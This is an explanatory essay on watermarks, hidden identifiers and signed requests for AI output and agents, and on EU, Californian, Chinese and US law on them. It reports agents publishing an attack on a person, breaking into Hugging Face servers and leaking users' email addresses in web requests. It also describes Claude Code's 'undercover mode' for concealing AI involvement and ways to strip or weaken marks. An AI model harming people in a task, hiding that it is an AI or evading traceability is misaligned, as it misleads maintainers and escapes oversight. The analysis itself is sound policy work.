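Keeping the use of identifiers secret has its clearest advantage against people who would switch to another model if they knew about it. Keeping only the key secret does not prevent them from switching. The advantage is small against distillers and resellers, who need the particular model. It is larger against hackers and harassers, but the most careful of them already have a reason to avoid hosted models, because providers keep logs.

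Identifiers are also hard to keep secret once a company uses them against someone. A person who loses an account or faces a court case will ask how the company knew. The company can either reveal the identifier or withhold the evidence, which leaves the person unable to challenge a possible mistake.

### A narrower version

A much narrower proposal withstands these objections. If a company already suspected particular accounts, it could get approval from a judge or another independent reviewer to mark only the answers it sent to those accounts, for a fixed period. The company would say publicly that it sometimes does this and how often, and would keep only the targets, timing and method secret.

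Such a mark could show where text went after the company sent it to an account, which logs cannot. Fifteen bits allow 32,768 different numbers, enough to give each account in the network of more than 20,000 its own. If text with those numbers later turned up in a rival's training data or a reseller's service, the company could tell which accounts had supplied it, as with a canary trap.

The reviewer would need to ask whether ordinary records could answer the question just as well, and who else the mark would affect. The second question matters especially for resellers, whose networks mix copying with unrelated customers' requests. Even a mark aimed at suspicious accounts would end up in some innocent people's work. A time limit would reduce the number of people affected, and identifying each account in the network by a number, without personal details, would reveal less about them.

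A targeted mark could even have helped a little in the Shambaugh case, because the agent kept running for six days after it published the attack. A provider with a shortlist of suspected accounts could have marked the answers it sent to each one and then checked the agent's new posts for the marks. The provider could have traced the attack itself directly only if it had already been marking every customer's text, because nobody had a reason to suspect the operator until the post was online.

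## The case for marking openly

A company can instead mark what its agents do and tell everyone about it. The main benefit is that people affected by an agent could then use the mark themselves. Hugging Face's staff and Transluce's researchers could not have done so with a secret mark. Users can also decide whether to accept an open mark, and anyone it implicates can ask how the company reads it and how often it is wrong.

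Companies can mark an agent's actions openly in two ways. They can put a disclosed watermark in the agent's text, which usually names only the machine. They can also attach an open identifier, such as a signature on a web request, which may name the company or person responsible.

### Anthropic's watermark

According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, Anthropic first disclosed its text watermark in a help centre update. It published a longer explanation, *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), on 14 August, about six weeks after developers exposed the punctuation marker in Claude Code.

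The help page left unclear whether the watermark contains anything about the user. In the explanation, Anthropic says that nobody could use the watermark or its key to recover information about a user, an organisation or a chat. A check gives only a probability that Claude helped write the text. It can't show that a person or another company's AI wrote it.

Anthropic applies the watermark in the model itself, so it also appears in text from Claude models that customers reach through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Only European law requires the watermark, but Anthropic applies it worldwide because it does not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region". Barnes & Thornburg point out that users cannot turn it off. For six older models, however, Anthropic warns that the text may not reliably carry the watermark if someone changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words.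 A developer using the API (the interface through which other software calls the model) can therefore weaken the watermark on those models without editing the text.

The watermark appears only where Claude had a free choice of words, so most code contains little of it. In the bug-fix example, the changed lines might contain almost none and the comments only a little.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* raises the worry that a press office could mark its own writing as AI-made by having Claude tidy or translate it. Anthropic's explanation suggests that these two cases differ. If Claude corrects only the grammar, nearly all the words are still the writer's, and there may be too few changes to detect. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a person's Polish speech that Claude translated into English would carry the mark just as a speech Claude made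 up would.

Users have to take the promise about identifying information on trust. To test it, an outsider would need to know which other patterns to look for, and a company could in principle use a different key for each customer. An auditor with access to the code that picks Claude's words could determine whether the promise is kept.

The promise also doesn't make Claude's text anonymous, since Anthropic may still have the conversation in its logs. People who favour this kind of mark tend to see that as a strength. Finding the user takes a second step, which a court or the company's own rules can control, and the mark alone doesn't identify the user to the many other people who might read it.

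### OpenAI's and Google's choices

OpenAI took longer. In July, its *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) said that the company already marked images, was adding marks to audio, and was still working towards marking text. It announced a text watermark on 5 October in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which called text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the system, called textGrain, covers eligible users in the European Union in both ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent. API customers anywhere can opt in.

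A programmer in Ohio who uses Claude Code therefore produces watermarked text, while a colleague who uses Codex does not. OpenAI's choice spares people outside Europe a mark that their laws don't require. It also leaves a large gap in tracing misuse, because someone who uses OpenAI's API to build an agent that harasses people has no reason to opt in to the watermark.

OpenAI also restricts who can check text for its mark. Researchers get access to the text detector first, whereas anyone can check images on the public page described in OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026). Mistaken results are more likely for text than for images, and OpenAI found in its own tests that editing can weaken the text mark (Southern, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, 2026).

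Google was marking text before the European rules took effect. Its research arm, Google DeepMind, published the SynthID-Text method in 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of it. Before publishing, Google DeepMind gave some users of its Gemini chatbot watermarked answers and found no statistically significant difference between their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and everyone else's. According to industry coverage cited by the United Nations University, Google now uses SynthID across text, photos, audio and video.

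### What European law requires of text

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form software can read and to make it detectable as artificial. The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and to those already on the market since 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

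The Act leaves the technical details open. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) fills in many of them. Anthropic counts around 190 signatories. Companies that sign get a simpler way to show that they comply, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page of the same name.

Under the Code, a company must put an imperceptible watermark in any free-form text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). Most files need both a watermark and a signed label in their metadata (information stored alongside the content). Plain text has nowhere to put such a label, so it needs only the watermark.

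A secret mark could not satisfy the law. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat marking and detection as a single duty, so a company that marks its output without providing a way to detect the mark has not complied. The Code normally requires companies to offer free detection to anyone who might come across the content, but for plain text they may restrict it to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because the results can mislead. Bontcheva and colleagues intend that restriction to end once the methods improve.

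They also require companies to supply each result, on request, as a signed file with a timestamp and a fingerprint of the checked text. This could help a programmer who is accused because of a watermark. Even if she can't use the detector herself, a researcher with access could run the check and give her a record that neither side can alter.

A maintainer who finds a suspicious pull request currently has to approach each AI company separately, because each has its own detector. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this. They can agree on a standard way of routing queries to the right detector, run a shared detector, or mark the content with a public "signpost" showing which detector to use. A signpost would let any reader see which company's AI had probably produced the text, without waiting for that company's approval.

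The Code limits what companies record and keep. It encourages them to record the AI system's name, their own name and the time in a file's metadata, and allows them to add the model's version. They are to leave out anything privacy-sensitive unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. Companies may also log outputs to look up a text later, but only if they let users control what is logged and how long it is kept. The detector must delete submitted text as soon as it has finished checking it.

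One clause of the Code makes it awkward to hide an account number in a watermark of this kind, because the company has to include any additional information the watermark contains in the detection result. A signatory that followed the clause would therefore show the number to the journalists and researchers who use its detector, though the Code lets companies give different users different levels of detail. The Code does not rule out a second, undisclosed mark next to the official one, so general data protection law would have to deal with that.

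### What European law requires of actions

The marking rule covers content that people perceive, so it misses most of what an agent does. An agent's web requests and browser actions are out of scope, as is its intermediate reasoning. The Commission also excludes source code, including comments that form an integral part of it. In the bug-fix example, the rule would work out like this:

| Part of the work | Does the AI Act require a mark? |
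|---|---|
| Explanation in the pull request, over 200 tokens | Yes |
| One-line commit message | No, too short |
| The code and the comments in it | No |
| The agent's reasoning while it worked | No |
| Request to a documentation website | No |
| Messages to another agent that nobody reads | No |

A company could comply fully while its agents broke into other people's servers without leaving a single mark.

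Article 50(1) requires AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, and the Commission's guidelines apply this to agents that make bookings, handle correspondence or negotiate contracts. The guidelines also require agents to disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". If the provider cannot predict whether an agent will interact with a person, it should design the agent to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely.

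The notice has to reach the person at or before the first contact, and the agent also has to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is. An invisible watermark or a line in the terms and conditions does not count as notice. The Commission recommends making the disclosure verifiable by others where feasible, and suggests using the EU's digital identity wallets, which could hold signed statements about an agent's identity and what its owner has authorised it to do.

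The duty to name the person goes further towards identifying users than any other European rule, but it has a weaker legal basis. The guidelines are not binding, and the Act itself requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI. The Court of Justice could decide that the Commission has read too much into the Act. It is also unclear whether a pseudonym would be enough. If it isn't, a programmer who contributes to a project under a pseudonym would have to reveal their real name to send an agent.

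There are exceptions for systems that the law authorises for investigating crime. The Commission's examples include an undercover AI agent, so European police may be able to use agents that conceal what they are.

### Hidden labels in California and China

California and China also require hidden labels, and both ask for something more specific than "an AI made this".

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, applies to companies whose generative AI has more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved its start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The Act covers images, video and audio but not text, so it doesn't affect most of a coding agent's work. In the content it covers, the company has to include a "latent disclosure" that people won't notice. As far as is technically feasible and reasonable, this has to convey the company's name, the system's name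 and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier.

The Act does not require the identifier to represent a user. It could be a serial number for the picture, though a company whose records link pictures to accounts could still use it to find the account. The legislature seems to have anticipated this. The Act requires each company to offer the public a free detection tool and bars the tool from displaying provenance data that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user.

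China's labelling measures, issued by four government bodies including the internet regulator, took effect on 1 September 2025. Services must put a visible label on many kinds of AI-generated content, including text, and a hidden label in the metadata of files. The hidden label identifies the content as AI-generated and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage but do not require watermarks. Users may ask for content without the visible label, but the provider must then log who received it and keep the log for at least six months.

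In China, a content number is easier to trace to a person than it is in California. Separate Chinese rules on synthetic content require providers to verify their users' real identities, for example through a phone or identity card number. A provider that also keeps records of its outputs can use a file's content number to find the account that generated it, and then the person who holds the account.

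| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2026; 2 December for older systems | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Plain text | Watermark if over 200 tokens | Not covered | Visible label on many services |
| Hidden payload | AI generated or altered this | Company, system, version, time, unique identifier | AI-generated, provider, content number |
| Who can read it | The public; for plain text, possibly only approved experts | The public, without personal data | Anyone who can open the metadata |

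All three sets of rules are public, so the practice isn't secret. But a user who knows that her pictures carry a hidden label may not know that it includes a number, or that the company can look the number up. Fully disclosing a mark means telling users these details as well as announcing that the mark exists.

### Identifiers for agents

Some actions leave no text behind, so several researchers would give the agent itself an identifier. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) propose one for each instance of a system, such as a single session with a chatbot. They compare it to an aircraft registration, which identifies a particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about 747s in general. Someone dealing with an agent could use the identifier to look up whether it has safety certificates, whom to contact if it malfunctions, and whether similar agents have caused incidents.

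Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most worthwhile where an agent can have large effects, such as when it moves money or contacts people. They do not rely on every developer volunteering, because a bank or an online shop could refuse to deal with agents that have no identifier. That would give honest developers a commercial reason to add one.

A session identifier need not reveal a name to whoever reads it, just as a car's number plate lets a witness report the car without learning who owns it. But if an agent kept the same identifier for months, websites could pool their data on its owner. Using a new identifier for each session prevents most of this tracking, but also makes a bad record easier to escape.

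### A signed web request, step by step

Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by a line of text in which the visitor's software names itself. Anyone can copy that line. The proposal by Meunier and Major, often called Web Bot Auth, replaces it with a signature that is hard to fake. Suppose OpenAI's web agent needs a page from a documentation site, docs.example.org:

1. In advance, OpenAI creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key to itself and publishes the public one at a standard location under chatgpt.com.
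2. When the agent is about to request the page, its software adds a header (a labelled line in the request) called Signature-Agent, which gives the address chatgpt.com.
3. The software puts together a short text containing docs.example.org, the Signature-Agent address, the time, an expiry time one hour later, a code for the key and the tag "web-bot-auth".
4. It signs this text with the private key. It then adds two more headers, one listing which items it signed and the other containing the signature.
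5. The site reads the address, fetches the public key from there and rebuilds the same short text from the request it has received. If the signature matches and has not expired, the request came from someone holding OpenAI's key.
6. The site decides whether to serve the page, limit the agent's speed or turn it away, and it can keep the signature in its log.

A thief who copied the headers and sent them to a different site would fail at step 5, because OpenAI's signature covers the site's name. Sending them to the same site within the hour might work. To prevent that, the software can include a random one-time value, and the site can reject any value it has already seen. The signature also protects only the items on the list. If the list leaves out the rest of the web address, the signature shows who was visiting but does not prove which page they asked for.

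The payload here identifies the owner of a key, OpenAI, but not the user. A site that has trouble with the agent knows to complain to OpenAI and can quote the exact time, so OpenAI can look for the session in its logs. For most purposes the site doesn't need to know who the user is, because it can block or slow down the agent without that information.

The US Department of Education could have used such a signature to identify whose agents were visiting its website, but only if the requests were signed. That depends on where the company does the signing. If only its official browsing tool signs requests, an agent that writes its own script to fetch a page will send unsigned ones. The company could sign more of these requests by signing traffic as it leaves its network, but it would still miss agents that find another way out, as those in the Hugging Face incident did.

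### Commit lines and undercover mode

Software projects can identify AI agents openly in commit messages. Under the Linux kernel's guidance on coding assistants, contributors should add an "Assisted-by" line with the agent's name and the model version. Agents must not add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code, because only a person can take that responsibility. Maintainers can therefore see from the two lines which agent was involved and which person is responsible for the contribution.

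Anthropic's own practice has been less consistent. Claude Code adds a co-author line to customers' commits by default. But its source code, which Anthropic accidentally published in March 2026, contained an "undercover mode" for employees working on public projects. In this mode, the agent had instructions to leave out co-author lines and any mention of being an AI, and not to reveal the codenames of unreleased models or the names of internal projects.

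According to comments in the code, the purpose was to stop employees' contributions from leaking internal information such as those codenames. This ordinary business concern explains why Anthropic would not want an unreleased model's name in a public commit. It doesn't explain why the agent had to hide that it was an AI, since a line reading "written with an AI assistant" would not have revealed the codenames.

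The mode would have harmed maintainers. A project such as matplotlib, which requires a human to understand every contribution, can hardly apply that rule when the agent has been told to conceal its role in the code. The mode also weakened Anthropic's position as an advocate of attribution, because the company had exempted its own staff from a default it set for everyone else. The text watermark now helps a little, because the explanation attached to a long pull request would carry it even if the commit line didn't mention the agent, though maintainers would need access to the detector.

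### What users should be told

Undercover mode and the punctuation marker both came to light because somebody read the code. Taken with the European rules, they suggest five things that a company should tell its users about any mark:

- Existence. Users should learn about the mark before it appears in their work, in the product or its release notes. A help page that few people visit is a poor substitute.
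- Payload. The company should list what the mark contains and also what someone could find out by combining it with the company's records. "A unique identifier" isn't enough if the company can match it to an account.
- Readers. Users should know which kinds of organisation can read the mark, and whether the police need a warrant to have an identifier matched to a person.
- Retention. An account number in a text lasts as long as the text does, but it stops pointing to anyone once the company deletes the list of numbers. Users need to know when that happens.
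- Opt-out. If users can switch the mark off, the company should explain how. If they can't, it should admit this, so that people who need an unmarked tool can choose another.

None of this requires a company to publish its detection key. Anthropic's watermark does fairly well on the five conditions. The company has disclosed that the mark exists, said that it contains nothing about the user, and explained who may check for it. Retention hardly matters because there is no identifier to look up. Users cannot opt out, but that is easier to defend when the mark doesn't identify anyone. The punctuation marker met none of the conditions until outsiders published it.

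The people who receive an agent's work also have an interest. An employee whose company uses Claude may never see Anthropic's terms, and neither will a maintainer who receives the agent's pull request. The European guidelines deal with this by having the agent itself inform people.

### What an agent should answer

Published rules on honesty suggest how an agent should respond when a user asks whether it marks its work. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, allows Claude to decline to share some information, such as its standing instructions. But Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, or create false impressions of itself. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells its models to refuse requests for confidential instructions without confirming or denying what the instructions contain.

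If a watermark is disclosed, the agent can easily answer questions about it honestly. It can explain that its longer texts carry a statistical mark showing that the model was probably involved, and that the company says the mark does not identify users. It can also tell users where to read more. It should add that it can't tell whether a given passage would test positive, because the software applies the mark while choosing words and the model has no access to the result.

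A secret mark makes honesty much harder. If the agent knows about the mark, it can refuse to answer questions about it, but a refusal reveals the mark unless the agent also refuses when there is no mark. If the company doesn't tell the agent, the agent may sincerely tell the user that it knows of no mark. The agent has not lied, but the user is left with a false belief that benefits the company. An agent that can run commands might also inspect its own software at the user's request and find the code, as Thereallo did, and the company would then have to decide whether to instruct it to keep quiet. Undercover mode shows that such an instruction is plausible.

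Under a sensible norm, an agent could decline to explain how a mark works but would never deny that one exists, and its developer would give it accurate information to answer questions about marks.

### Misusers who avoid open marks

The usual objection to open marks is that they will be missing where people need them. A harasser can switch off the commit line, a reseller can delete the documented field, and a hacker can run an open-weight model that adds no mark.

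The objection is strongest against labels that a user can remove with a setting. It is weaker against a disclosed watermark, because a misuser who knows about the watermark still has to rewrite the text, translate it with another tool or switch to another model, and some will not bother. OpenAI's watermark is easier to avoid than Anthropic's, because customers outside Europe get one only if they ask for it.

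The risk that people will avoid an open mark also matters less when the harm is unintended, as in the break-in at Hugging Face and probably the attack on Scott Shambaugh. Shambaugh didn't have the name of anyone responsible for the agent. The European guidelines would have an agent provide such a name, but this agent's operator ran it on free software and could have deleted any instruction to do so.

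A missing mark can be informative if nearly all honest agents carry one. Suppose a website gets 1,000 automated requests a day, of which 100 are abusive, and no abuser marks its requests. If only 10% of the honest requests are marked, the unmarked ones consist of 810 honest and 100 abusive requests, so about 11% are abusive, barely more than the 10% among all requests. If 90% of the honest requests are marked, the unmarked ones consist of 90 honest and 100 abusive requests, so more than half are abusive. The site could then reasonably slow down unmarked requests or ask for proof of identity.

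This works only if the site can tell automated requests from human ones. People do not sign their visits, and an agent that operates an ordinary browser looks much like a person. Adding 9,000 human visits to the unsigned group lowers its abusive share to about 1%, so strict treatment of unsigned visitors would mostly affect people. Open signatures are therefore more useful on interfaces meant for machines, such as one for placing orders automatically, than on public web pages.

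Relying on missing marks also carries a risk. Once sites demand signatures, whoever hands out the accepted keys can decide which agents get to use the web, and a small developer or a privacy-minded user running a model at home may be shut out. Meunier and Major's design lets anyone with a web address publish a key, but a site can still choose to accept only the keys of a few large companies.

Open marks will still miss people who would stop using a commercial model if they learned that it marked their work. Nobody has published an estimate of how many people would do this.

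## The privacy and consent case against identifying users

Disclosing a mark does not make it harmless. If an agent's commits contain a programmer's account number, anyone with the account list can trace her, whether or not she knows the number is there. Some critics therefore object to any mark that can lead to a person, even if the company discloses it. They can accept a mark that names only the product, and would require a legal demand for the provider's logs to identify the user.

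The privacy and consent arguments against identifying users concern anonymous speech, new uses for old identifiers, linking and loyalty. A design that addresses one of these concerns may not address the others.

### Anonymous speech

In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court held that anonymous political leaflets are protected speech, so Ohio could not punish Margaret McIntyre for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The US Constitution restrains governments, so it wouldn't stop an AI company from marking text on its own initiative, but a law requiring account numbers in people's writing would face a serious constitutional challenge.

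Whistleblowers have more to lose than most anonymous writers. Suppose a nurse has an agent polish a report about dangerous understaffing, removes her name and sends it to a newspaper from a new email address. If the wording carries her account number, the report can still be traced to her. A secret mark is worse for her than a disclosed one because she has no reason to rewrite the text. Disclosure warns some people, but a nurse who has never thought about watermarks probably hasn't read the notice.

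A throwaway email address might not protect her account either. VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* reports that Anthropic may ask some users for an identity document and a photo or video of their face. An account number could then lead to a verified legal name.

The provider's logs already contain the nurse's draft, as supporters of marks can point out, but the hospital doesn't know which company to ask, and a court would want reasons before ordering disclosure. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court said that a company had to try to notify its anonymous critics and produce evidence for its claims before it could learn their names. With a number in the text, the hospital would know which company to ask. If the AI company also matched numbers to accounts on request, the hospital could identify the nurse without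 anyone having to weigh her interests.

### Uses that nobody planned

A company may create an identifier to catch hackers, but copyright owners, divorce lawyers and governments trying to find a critic may then ask the company to identify users too. Litigants have already sought AI companies' logs. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing it for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence.

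A mark makes the problem worse because it stays in the text. Someone who publishes an essay in 2026 accepts the company's policy at that time, but the number in the essay will still be readable in 2036, when the company may have a different owner and the country a different government. The company could delete its account list to protect the writer, but that would also make the number useless for tracing. A user-level mark still works after the company has deleted the conversation, which is much of its advantage over logs but also, to a privacy critic, a reason not to have one.

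Identifiers can also reach third parties without anyone intending it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code schickte Mailadressen an Websites*, describes how Claude sent users' email addresses to websites. Programmers had complained that Claude invented names when it filled in the author field of code comments, so Anthropic began showing the model the address on the user's account. Some websites ask automated visitors for a contact address, and when Claude wrote its own commands to fetch web pages, it sometimes put the user's address in the User-Agent header, which identifies the visiting software. It continued to do this even though the context had included an instruction about the address since August.

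A user who reported the behaviour on 5 November blamed it for dozens of scam emails a day, though nobody has shown that the spam came from these requests. Anthropic confirmed the fault, apologised and added a safeguard. Lazzaroni (2026), writing for Cyberattaque.org, reports that the first complaints dated from April and that tests published on 9 November raised doubts about the safeguard. Anthropic supplied the address for one harmless purpose and never meant it to be a mark, but strangers' servers received it.

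### Linking two documents

Someone can use an identifier without knowing whom it stands for. Suppose the nurse's hospital has access to a watermark detector that returns account numbers but not names. The hospital runs the detector on the anonymous report and on signed emails that staff wrote with the same agent, then looks for a match. With a 30-bit number, two unrelated accounts would match by chance about once in a billion comparisons.

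Shortening the number helps less when the hospital only has to search among its own employees. A 10-bit tag has 1,024 values, so among 800 million users, about 780,000 people would share each one. But if the hospital has 500 employees, on average fewer than one other employee would share the nurse's tag.

This reader is plausible, since Anthropic already opens its text detector to businesses that need to check their own Claude output for legal reasons. Its watermark contains no account number, so a hospital could not use it today to link texts from the same account. If it did contain one, scrambling the number would not prevent this, because the same account would produce the same scrambled value every time.

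Linking also undoes pseudonyms. A programmer may contribute to one project under her own name and to another, perhaps a tool for evading censorship, under an invented one. If the same identifier appears in both sets of commits, it links the two names, even if the company never answers a request for information.

### Loyalty

An agent is useful only if its user lets it see a great deal. According to *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy, Claude Code sees code and the output of commands, while Claude's desktop agents may see files, emails, calendars and the screen. People allow this because they expect the agent to work for them, as an accountant would. Critics argue that software trusted in this way should not also collect evidence about its user.

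Agents can observe how people behave as well as what they ask for. Scientific American reported that developers had examined the Claude Code source that leaked in March and found code that appeared to scan prompts for swearing and phrases such as "this sucks", and to log that the user had been negative. A company might want that information just to improve the product, but few users would have guessed that the software was recording their mood.

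The comparison with professionals only partly supports the critics, because banks must report suspicious transactions to the authorities and may not tell the customer. But legislatures imposed that duty publicly, and it applies when a bank has a specific suspicion. Putting an account number in every text would also identify customers nobody suspects.

The loyalty argument also applies more strongly to some marks than to others. An account number that the company adds on its own server reveals nothing about the files on a user's computer. An agent that inspects the computer and sends back what it finds has a more serious conflict of interest. The Claude Code marker did this on a small scale when it checked the clock and the server address. Malwarebytes points out that people who give a coding assistant access to their files expect bugs and perhaps some telemetry, "but not a hidden channel".

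### Do terms of service amount to consent?

Companies usually tell users about data collection in terms of service or a privacy policy. That is better than not telling them, but accepting a long document in order to use a product is weak evidence that someone agreed to one line in it. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a box the website had already ticked did not count as consent.

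A company that wanted to trace misuse would probably not ask users for consent. The GDPR lets companies use personal data on other grounds, including their "legitimate interests" (such as preventing fraud) if the user's interests do not outweigh them. Some marks could therefore be lawful even if no user had agreed to them, though they might still be unethical.

Consent also requires that users have an alternative. Someone in Canada who dislikes Claude's text watermark can switch to ChatGPT, because OpenAI marks its text only in the EU. A user in France has far fewer options among hosted services, since the law requires all of them to mark longer texts. That user could run an open-weight model at home, but doing so takes hardware and some skill.

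So far this lack of choice does little harm to privacy, because these companies say their marks don't identify users. It would matter much more if account numbers became standard. Providers might adopt them together, through a law or an industry code. Users who objected would then have no other provider to switch to, so disclosing the practice would not give them a choice.

### People who never agreed

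Employees often use whichever agent their employer buys. The employer accepts the terms, manages the accounts and can usually see which account belongs to whom. European data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely consent to monitoring, because refusing an employer can have consequences. German law gives staff a collective say, through works councils, before a company introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour. A secret mark would deprive the works council of that say, and the employer might not know about the mark either.

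A user's mark can also end up on other people's words. Holland & Hart's *Claude Leaves a Mark*, a law firm's note for lawyers, stresses that Claude's watermark shows that Claude processed a text, not who wrote it. If the watermark included an account number, a text could be traced to the person who used Claude to edit it. If a journalist had an agent translate a leaked memo, for example, the published translation would be traceable to the journalist's account, and the company's logs for that account might hold the original memo, including details the journalist had removed to protect the source.

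Hidden identifiers also affect the people who receive what an agent writes, who never agreed to them. Email tracking pixels, tiny images that let a sender see when someone opens a message, raise a similar problem. ZTFR's *Privacy Newsletter May 2026* (2026) describes the French data protection authority's new rules on these pixels as strict. A watermark is less intrusive than a pixel because it sends nothing from the recipient's device. But if the recipient edits the message and passes it on, their words carry someone else's identifying number.

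### An account number in a commit, under European law

Suppose an AI company hides an account number in the commit messages and pull request descriptions its agent writes. A programmer in Lyon uses the agent to contribute to a public project under a pseudonym.

The GDPR covers information about anyone who can be identified directly or indirectly, and it lists identification numbers among its examples. The company holds the account list, so the number is personal data for the company. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice accepted that the same coded record can be personal data for one holder and not for another who has no realistic way of identifying the person. For a maintainer without a detector, the number would probably not be personal data.

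An organisation with a detector might not be able to treat a hidden account number as anonymous. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted guidelines on when data is anonymous. The lawyers Patašiūtė and Prakapavičius summarise its three criteria as no record isolation, no linkage and no inference. A constant account number fails at least the first two, because anyone who can read it can pick out one contributor's work and connect it across projects.

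The company must also tell the programmer what it does with her data and why, who receives it, and how long it keeps it. A secret number appears to break this rule. The company might argue that it generated the number instead of collecting it from her. An exception could then apply if telling people would seriously impair the purpose of using the data. Even then, the company would have to protect her in other ways, such as by making the information public. The exception could support keeping a detection method secret, but it is a poor basis for hiding the whole practice.

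Even if the company discloses the number, it still has to show that the number is necessary. The law requires companies to collect no more than their purpose demands, and a regulator would ask why ordinary logs were not enough. The company could justify the number more easily for misuse that comes to light after the logs are gone than for misuse it could find the same day.

Purpose limits would apply next. If the company justified the number as a defence against hacking, it could not use it to help a customer find out who had criticised that customer online without a new legal basis or a good argument that the two purposes were compatible. A valid court order could still compel the company to hand over the match, so this rule restrains the company more than the state.

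Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive separately requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or reads information from it, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for. The rule applies even if the information isn't personal. It would clearly be relevant to an agent that read an account number from a settings file and copied it into a commit without being asked. It is harder to apply if the company's server hid the number in the wording of an explanation and the programmer's computer only saved the result, although she asked for the explanation and not the number.

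The 2026 marker fits the device rule better than the hypothetical commit does, because Claude Code read the computer's time zone and server setting and sent out a coded result. Anthropic would find it hard to defend this abuse check as "strictly necessary" to provide the service, since the program worked without it before and after the experiment.

No European data protection authority appears to have announced a case about the marker, and there appears to be no public complaint about it. The nearest example is a complaint about another product, the Claude desktop app. On 27 April 2026 the blogger That Privacy Guy complained to Malta's data protection authority that the app had written files to his computer 18 times in seven weeks without consent. The files let a browser communicate with a program on the same machine. The complaint relies on Article 5(3), so a decision could show how the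 authorities apply that rule to AI software. Lawyers' published notes on Anthropic's marks, such as those by Barnes & Thornburg and Holland & Hart, discuss the August watermark rather than the marker.

### The same commit under US law

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, which it defines as statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Failing to tell users about a hidden account number could qualify, especially if the company advertised its agent as private. The FTC would have to show that users would have cared about the number, which seems easy for people who contribute under pseudonyms and harder for staff who sign everything with their real names.

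Disclosing the identifiers only deep in the terms might not protect the company from an accusation of deception. In 2009 the FTC accused the retailer Sears of deception over software that tracked people's online activity in great detail. Sears, which settled the case, had paid customers $10 to install the software and had described the tracking fully only deep inside a long licence agreement.

Customers can also sue under state laws. According to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*, a federal magistrate judge in California let part of a proposed class action against Anthropic go ahead because the company's advertising was "plausibly misleading". That case is about how much use the paid plans allow, and there seems to be no comparable US case about the marker.

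American law therefore gives weight to what a company says about its marks. If the company says nothing, people can still argue about what users expected, but if it publicly denies identifying anyone while identifying users, it has made a false statement.

### The "spymarks" essay and the 136 bits

brand's *Spymarks, not Watermarks* (2026) would give such marks a name of their own. A "spymark" is a hidden signal that makes people's work traceable without their knowledge or consent. The essay contrasts it with the labels in photo and music files, which owners can inspect, edit and delete. It applies the word to SynthID, Google's watermarking system, on the ground that the signal could carry a database number leading to a user's name, address and other records.

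An image watermark can hold enough data to identify individual users. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) confirms that SynthID-O, one version of the watermark, can hold 136 bits in an image of 512 by 512 pixels. The essay divides these into a 64-bit database number and 72 bits for correcting errors. The 64-bit number is ample, since 33 bits would be enough to give everyone alive a unique number.

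After common edits such as cropping and compression, Gowal and colleagues recovered 99.59% of the bits correctly on average. If errors struck each bit independently, only about 57% of the images would yield all 136 bits correctly (0.9959 to the power of 136). The true share is probably higher, because real errors tend to cluster in badly damaged images, but a designer would still need the spare bits for error correction. Even so, the essay is right that an account number would fit.

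The essay offers no evidence that Google actually puts one there. Gowal and colleagues describe a payload that distinguishes between customer companies using the same watermarking service. They mention numbering individual users only when discussing other researchers' work. They also write that adapting the payload lets them serve "different generative models, users and deployment scenarios", but they don't explain what "users" means. Google does not seem to have published an explicit denial.

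Anthropic says that nobody can trace its text watermark to a user, and according to its *Check if a file was made with Claude*, its file labels carry no identifying information either. OpenAI, which uses SynthID for its images and audio, says that its signals do not include "details about the user, organization, or prompt". Anthropic's promise is more complete. A meaningless serial number that OpenAI could look up to identify the user might not count as a detail about the user, but Anthropic's promise would clearly rule one out.

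Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. PPC Land, a trade publication, notes that SynthID has no public decoder, so anyone who wants to test an image must send it to Google. By May 2026 Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos. An independent audit of what the payloads contain would do more to settle the matter than new terminology would.

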